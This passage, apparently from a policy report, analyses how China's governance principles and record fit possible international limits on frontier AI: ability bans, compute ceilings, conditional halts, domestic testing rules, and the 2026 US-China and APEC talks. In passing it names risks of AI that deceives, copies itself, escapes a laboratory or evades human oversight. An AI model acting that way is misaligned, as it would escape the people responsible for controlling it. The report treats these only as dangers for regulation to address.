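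Dong proposes that rivals design verification together. Independent testers would run repeatable tests, tamper-evident records would show which model ran and what it did, and cryptography would prove this to outsiders without revealing the model's weights. Dong points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control without first trusting each other, but warns that arms-control inspections offer only limited guidance because AI models are opaque and change quickly. Dong does not say whether states should accept a cap, though such joint testing would make one much easier to enforce.

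*Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports on a state newspaper essay by Liao Fan, who directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Liao argues from development, accusing a few rich economies of taking data from developing countries and keeping the profits. Liao wants regulation centred on the UN, shared security protocols and help for poorer countries. Liao also opposes exclusive technology blocs, so on this view any limit written by such a bloc would be unacceptable, even a sensible one. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a column for a Singaporean newspaper, similarly concludes that Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards.

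Zeng Yi is the clearest supporter of binding limits among these scholars. Zeng signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and argues for limits mainly on the grounds of human survival. That argument applies to every country, so it avoids the dispute over whose security counts, but it persuades only people who believe the danger is real.

### The three kinds of limit against the three principles

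The table applies each principle to an ability ban, a compute ceiling and a conditional halt.

| | Sovereignty | Equal development rights | UN centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability ban** | Fits. Each state enforces the ban on its own developers, and a breach could harm its neighbours. Foreign testing of secret models is the sore point. | Fits best. No country needs a system that designs pathogens in order to develop. Small biology laboratories may need help to comply. | Fits. States have made weapons bans through UN bodies before, and the text of a ban needs revising less often than a number does. |
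| **Ceiling** | Fits with difficulty. Outsiders need records of chips and training runs, but not the model itself. Majority votes to lower the number would be a problem. | Fits if it is uniform and countries below it can get chips. Otherwise it would be equal only on paper. | Fits with difficulty. The UN could adopt the treaty, but 193 states could not revise the number quickly, so they would need a technical body. |
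| **Conditional halt** | Fits worst. Somebody must decide when a company may resume work, and a foreign body with that power would be supervising a national industry. | Doubtful. Rich companies can pay for tests and influence their design, while others need cheap testing that they trust. | Open. The UN's scientific panel can describe the evidence but may not prescribe policy, so states would have to create another body. |

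The ability ban does best, especially for biological and chemical weapons, because states have already outlawed those weapons. It might also cover cyberattacks. In its chair's statement, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) warned that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure. But defenders need models that find software flaws as much as attackers do, so banning that ability would prevent a lot of useful work. Negotiators would probably have to ban the uncontrolled release of such models, as the Red Lines campaign suggests, but let companies build them.

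A ceiling intrudes less on sovereignty than it might seem to, because inspectors can check it without running the model. A ban on certain abilities fits China's principles better, but a secretive government may find it easier to let others check a ceiling.

A conditional halt fits the three principles poorly, even though China's own idea of testing systems by risk level and managing them in tiers leads naturally to one. China suggests in the Action Plan that countries recognize each other's national tests, which would let each state's regulator decide when its own companies could resume. This would protect sovereignty but weaken the halt, since regulators could be lenient.

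### A limit agreed by Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could agree a ceiling between themselves and then invite every other country to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a similar treaty, in which the two countries lead a coalition that restricts the scale of training and are the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement. The council could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but the draft favours keeping it small so that it can respond quickly.

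The US and China have begun to talk directly about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported an agreement on a channel in September. After the two leaders met again in November, Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary on one result, which restricts how armies use AI but not what anyone may build. China evidently does not think UN centrality forbids bilateral agreements. A bilateral agreement may also be the only kind Washington would consider, since Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported American opposition to global rules that same month.

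A ceiling that bound only the two signatories would be consistent with all three principles. Each would have consented, neither would have a privilege the other lacked, and no other country would have to do anything. The invitation is harder to reconcile with China's stated positions. In its July position paper, China rejected governance by a "small circle" of states, and a two-member council would be about as small a circle as possible. When American technology leaders called for a slowdown in September, a Chinese spokesperson answered that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own and that the framework should be based on broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). A council of two would involve more than one country but would hardly represent broad consensus, and in the 1960s Beijing condemned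 the nuclear treaty as just this sort of arrangement between superpowers.

The two governments could partly meet the objection by submitting the text to the General Assembly, letting other states amend it and giving them seats on the council. They would lose speed and control, the main advantages of starting alone. Other states would also want assurance that the two could not later raise the ceiling for themselves.

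Chips would cause the most difficulty. If some countries stayed outside the treaty, companies could train forbidden models there, so the two powers would want to restrict chip sales to those countries. China has accepted a similar rule for the most dangerous chemicals. But hospitals and banks also need AI chips, so cutting off a country would deny its people far more than a dangerous product. The parties could instead sell chips to outsiders on condition that data centres identified their customers. The American rule of November 2026 includes such a condition, and Beijing called that rule economic coercion. China could defend a similar condition more easily if the treaty also bound American companies and any country could escape the condition by joining, but a government that had refused to join would see little difference from the American rule.

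### Conditions for a limit that fits the texts

China's texts and the two treaty precedents indicate what conditions a limit would have to meet to be consistent with all three principles.

1. **Consent.** States would accept the limit by ratifying a treaty. Stricter limits adopted later would need fresh consent, or at least a right to object, because China opposes rules that some countries impose on others.
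2. **The same rule for everyone.** The limit would also cover powerful models that already exist, so that it did not repeat the inequality that China criticised in the nuclear treaty.
3. **A narrow definition.** The treaty would name the forbidden ability or measure precisely and leave ordinary AI development alone. This would answer China's complaint that governments stretch the concept of national security.
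4. **A right to peaceful use.** Parties that complied would get access to chips, safe models and testing, on terms clear enough to enforce. Article XI of the chemical convention shows how long a vague promise can keep governments arguing.
5. **Joint verification.** Experts from several countries, China included, would design the tests, and inspectors would protect companies' secrets. Otherwise Beijing could treat an unfavourable result as a rival's opinion.
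6. **Openness to all states.** A few governments could write the first draft, but others would need a real chance to change it, and the General Assembly would endorse the result.
7. **Agreed penalties.** Parties would accept the penalties in advance. States outside could lose the benefits of the treaty, but would face no sanctions beyond that.

A binding limit doesn't need a fixed term, but one would probably help, because a government worried about giving up control permanently may accept a limit that expires. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear forces, as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI limit. START ran for 15 years, could be extended by five, and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. But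 an expiry date also gives every company a reason to prepare for when the limit ends.

Some of these conditions conflict with one another or with what a cap needs to work. The right to chips in the fourth condition would require Washington to loosen the export controls it uses to keep its lead, which China could not bring about on its own. The first condition protects states from unwelcome changes, but a compute ceiling that nobody may lower without every party's consent would become less strict as methods became more efficient. Negotiators could agree in advance on a formula that lowered the ceiling as efficiency improved, so that states consented once to the whole schedule. They would then have to agree on how to measure efficiency, and companies treat many of their best methods as trade secrets.

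## What China has accepted and refused in practice

Chinese officials would bring some experience to a negotiation over how to measure AI models. Since 2024 they have used numerical tests to judge AI services in China, and they can block the public release of a service that fails. The tests mostly cover what a system tells its users and rarely what it can do.

### Rules for companies in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued most of the rules in the table, alone or with other ministries. All of these rules bind companies.

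| Rule | In force since | Main duty | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File details of algorithms that can sway public opinion | The application |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Mark altered images, voices and video, and check users' identities | The application |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register; use lawful training data | Mainly the application, partly the training |
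| Ethics review of research | December 2023 | Get expert review before developing certain sensitive systems | The model or system itself |
| Labelling of AI-made content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden marks in the file's data | The output |

Registration formally only informs the regulator, but in practice officials test a chatbot and companies wait for the result before launching it. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the process.

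TC260, the standards committee that later wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework, published the test in February 2024. A company must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, including subversion, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. It must put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

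This works like a conditional halt, but the test measures a model's answers rather than its capabilities. A model that could plan a serious cyberattack but declines when asked would do well, while a much weaker one that talked freely about the 1989 crackdown in Beijing would lose marks. In the same document, TC260 told companies to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass marks for those risks.

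The 2023 rules on generative AI also exempt companies, universities and institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A company could train a model of any size and use it internally, for instance to write its successor's code, without registering it. This is a serious gap for a capability limit, because some of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers could arise before a system has any customers.

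The ethics rules come closest to regulating the model itself. Developers need approval from their own ethics committee before they build a highly autonomous decision system for settings that put safety or health at risk, or a model that can mobilise public opinion. Experts arranged by the authorities then conduct a second review and can object to the project. The ministries chose these two categories of system by purpose and social effect, so a general-purpose model that is good at biology does not obviously fall into either.

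China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Read literally, "whole life cycle" would include training and internal use. The effect depends on the form the standards take, because Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended. The labelling standard is mandatory. The registration test became a recommended standard in 2025, but companies still follow it because officials use it to judge applications.

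The law itself could take much longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, first put an AI law on its annual legislative plan in 2023, and the legislature's standing committee normally reads a bill three times before passing it. In August 2023 scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would require developers to get a permit for any AI on a "negative list". If officials listed dangerous abilities, that would amount to licensing by capability. The scholars left the contents of the list to the government, which has not adopted their draft.

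China also has legal tools to restrict the export of a strong model. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including the kind that recommends videos on TikTok, to its list of technologies that need an export licence. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with export rules.

China's export controls are poorly suited to open models. The technology-export rules cover transfers through trade, investment or economic cooperation, which arguably do not include publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. The Export Control Law of 2020 is broader. It applies when Chinese organisations supply controlled items to foreign ones, and ministries could use it to require a licence before a company published the weights of a very capable model. Such a rule would restrict access to the model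 without limiting what the company could build. It would also weaken China's complaint about American barriers and cut off the developing countries that rely on Chinese open models.

### Frontier thresholds and autonomous weapons

Abroad, China has signed general warnings about powerful AI more readily than plans to set thresholds for it. In November 2023, two weeks after the Initiative, it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain. The declaration is not binding, but its signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

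At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 states and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for when a frontier model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They mentioned models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. This is the most direct evidence of how Beijing has responded to an international plan to define dangerous capability. However, the plan was voluntary and its sponsors were mostly American allies, so China may have objected to the sponsors, the thresholds, or both.

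The Chinese company Zhipu went further than its government. In Seoul, it joined 15 other AI developers in promising to set risk thresholds for their models, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise amounts to a conditional halt, but each company sets its own thresholds and nobody can enforce it.

China's position on autonomous weapons shows a similar reluctance to restrict development. In April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva, Chinese diplomats said they wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but made clear that the ban would not cover developing them. They also defined such weapons narrowly, as lethal weapons that act without any human control throughout their mission, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that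 chose its own targets but that a commander could recall would not qualify. The ban would restrict armies little, because few would want a weapon that met the whole definition.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment is the best-known agreement on AI between China and the United States, although neither government had ever proposed to give that decision to a machine. Both governments included the commitment in their own accounts of the meeting, which makes it harder for either to deny.

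Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a document on military AI from a conference in Seoul, which about sixty governments endorsed. The document called for human control over nuclear weapons, but it also covered many other subjects, so China may have refused for other reasons. Still, Beijing was evidently willing to accept the principle directly with Washington after declining to endorse it alongside many other governments.

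The Lima statement is a political commitment with no inspectors or penalties. It would allow an army to use AI to detect incoming missiles, estimate where they will land and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. If the president had six minutes to decide and the system was wrong, human control would be weak. The statement also does not limit how capable these systems may be.

The Biden administration and the Chinese government held one formal dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint text.

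### The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi revived the dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026 by agreeing to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that such talks give Washington useful insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a fair argument for holding them, but it also gives Chinese delegates a reason to say as little as possible.

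By September, AI had become part of trade talks between China and the United States. Just before Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries' teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Discussing AI alongside tariffs brings it to senior officials' attention, but also makes it easier for either side to exchange a safety measure for something unrelated, or to suspend it when the trade talks go badly.

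The visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the most concrete results of the year. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the American and Chinese announcements side by side, and they match almost clause for clause. Both say the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views", so neither government promised to make decisions there.

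The two announcements use different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, and said that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could matter in a treaty. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something much narrower, and a ban on building it would be a capability limit. If American officials use the word for all AI, negotiators will have to define it before they can agree on such a ban.

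Neither government defined an "AI-related incident" when it announced the channel. A self-copying system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would presumably count, and a quick warning would let American hospitals and power companies prepare. But the warning would come after developers had built the system and lost control of it. The channel also works only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

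Analysts quoted by CBS News saw no major breakthrough at the September summit but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the two sides gave noticeably different accounts.

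| Subject | American account or press report | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | Agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI | Xi said both countries "should" coordinate against AI safety risks |
| Human control | People should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |
| Superintelligence | Trump said the leaders discussed it, without defining it | Not mentioned |
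| Dialogue and incident channel | – | Not mentioned |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The point about military decisions comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom AsiaOne quoted. The Chinese column follows Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua reported that the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but it presented the remarks on AI as Xi's own view of what the countries should do.

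Chinese officials may have agreed to more in the talks than they published. If so, they can still deny it, unlike the 2024 Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, which they made publicly. Bessent's version would also extend the Lima commitment to every military decision that uses AI, while weakening "control" to "involved". A person who approves a hundred targets an hour from a list is involved in each decision but has little control over it.

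Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that differences over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved at the Shenzhen meeting, which took place three days after Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centres. Nobody announced a limit on models at any of the three summits.

### The AI statement at APEC

China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in 2026 and could therefore set much of its agenda. APEC would be an unusually useful place to discuss a limit on training compute because its members together control most of the supply of advanced chips. The 21 members include the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, as well as Taiwan, which takes part as "Chinese Taipei" because APEC's members are economies rather than states.

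China began with an official forum in Chengdu on 24 July, whose statement (APEC, 2026) encouraged AI development that "prioritizes security" and asked members to exchange good practice on infrastructure, training and data. The passage most relevant to capability is on open-source models. It says members should support models whose developers use strong safeguards in building and deploying them (在开发和部署过程中采用强大安全保障措施). This is an early form of a release condition, and China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models, endorsed it. But members only "encourage" one another to do this, and nobody described what a strong safeguard would be.

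China proposed a separate text on AI for the APEC leaders' meeting in November. According to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), it would have encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy, and called for safe and trusted development and action on the digital divide. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' talks, said on 17 November that members had reached an important consensus on AI-related issues. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that they had discussed the safe deployment and responsible application of AI.

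Two days later the leaders adopted a statement with a different emphasis, the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (APEC, 2026). It is probably the final form of China's proposal, since it also recommends using technology in health, education and energy, and the leaders adopted no other technology statement at the summit. It mentions artificial intelligence only in the title of an earlier document, the APEC AI Initiative for 2026–2030, and otherwise refers to "digital and emerging technologies". The leaders promised training, better internet access, help for small businesses and protection for workers, but wrote nothing about AI safety.

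The leaders' wording in Shenzhen was vaguer than a year earlier, when they had discussed AI by name. APEC's 2025 Initiative opens with AI's potential to "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide". China, as host, accepted the vaguer wording, but APEC works by consensus, so any member could have insisted on it, and the published texts do not identify which one did.

In their main declaration, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), known in English as the Shenzhen Outlook, APEC leaders encouraged members to deal with risks such as data leaks, online fraud and the "deliberate misuse" (蓄意滥用) of AI for malicious activities. They left out accidents and loss of control, although Xi raised human control with Trump in Shenzhen on the day the leaders adopted the text.

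The APEC leaders reaffirmed that APEC cooperation is voluntary, non-binding and by consensus (自主自愿、非约束性和协商一致), so a member could ignore every sentence about technology in their text without breaking a legal obligation.

### Answers to the American calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. None of them presented a draft agreement to the Chinese government, so Chinese officials could reject the warnings or the people giving them without having to accept or refuse a limit.

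The foreign ministry gave a more diplomatic answer than the charge of fearmongering that Thorbecke reported, and asked for broad consensus. On 28 September a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo Jiakun, speaking for the ministry, said that China upheld the UN as the main channel and was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo did not say whether frontier development should slow down.

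The reply is odd in one respect, because American companies have the most computing power and a pause that bound only them would help Chinese developers catch up. A government interested only in the race might have welcomed it. But Beijing had reasons to be suspicious. In January 2025 Amodei had argued for strict controls on chip exports to China, and that September Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. A Chinese official could easily read Amodei's call for restraint as a plan to slow China first.

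Commentary in China, including work by Dong and Zeng Yi and the *Qiushi* essay, could discuss the danger itself more freely. It matters because officials read it, but it cannot commit the government.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay Amodei published on 30 November, outlines laws for frontier companies that include outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. These are proposals for American law, but they show what China would have to add to match them. Chinese regulators already test chatbots before release and have more power over companies than American officials do. But the 2023 rules give them no general power to block a training run, and exempt systems that do not serve the public, which covers the internal use that Amodei wants to delay.

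### Binding duties and political promises

The WAICO Agreement is the only AI treaty China has ratified, and it requires members to pay dues and cooperate but not to restrict any model. China's other international commitments on AI, from Bletchley to Shenzhen, are political. The United States has not accepted a binding limit either, and no government has offered China one. The evidence on China's approach to capability rules is therefore limited to a few voluntary cases. In Seoul, China stayed out of work on thresholds, and in Geneva it wanted to restrict the use of a weapon but not its development. The Chengdu wording on safeguards for open models, by contrast, is weak evidence that China would accept such rules.

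At home China has accepted much more, requiring its companies to submit to supervision that would be hard to negotiate between countries. When officials inspect a generative AI service, the company must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithms work. An international inspector would want much of the same information, but the Chinese government has not offered to share it.

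The regulator could use part of this system to ban AI services with certain dangerous abilities, without a treaty or even a new law. It could add tests for help with pathogens or cyberattacks to the registration process, have its own experts try to get past the model's refusals, and withhold registration from any service that failed. Chinese companies would then be unable to legally offer such a service to Chinese users. The developer could still run the model internally, and anyone abroad could use it if the developer had published the weights.
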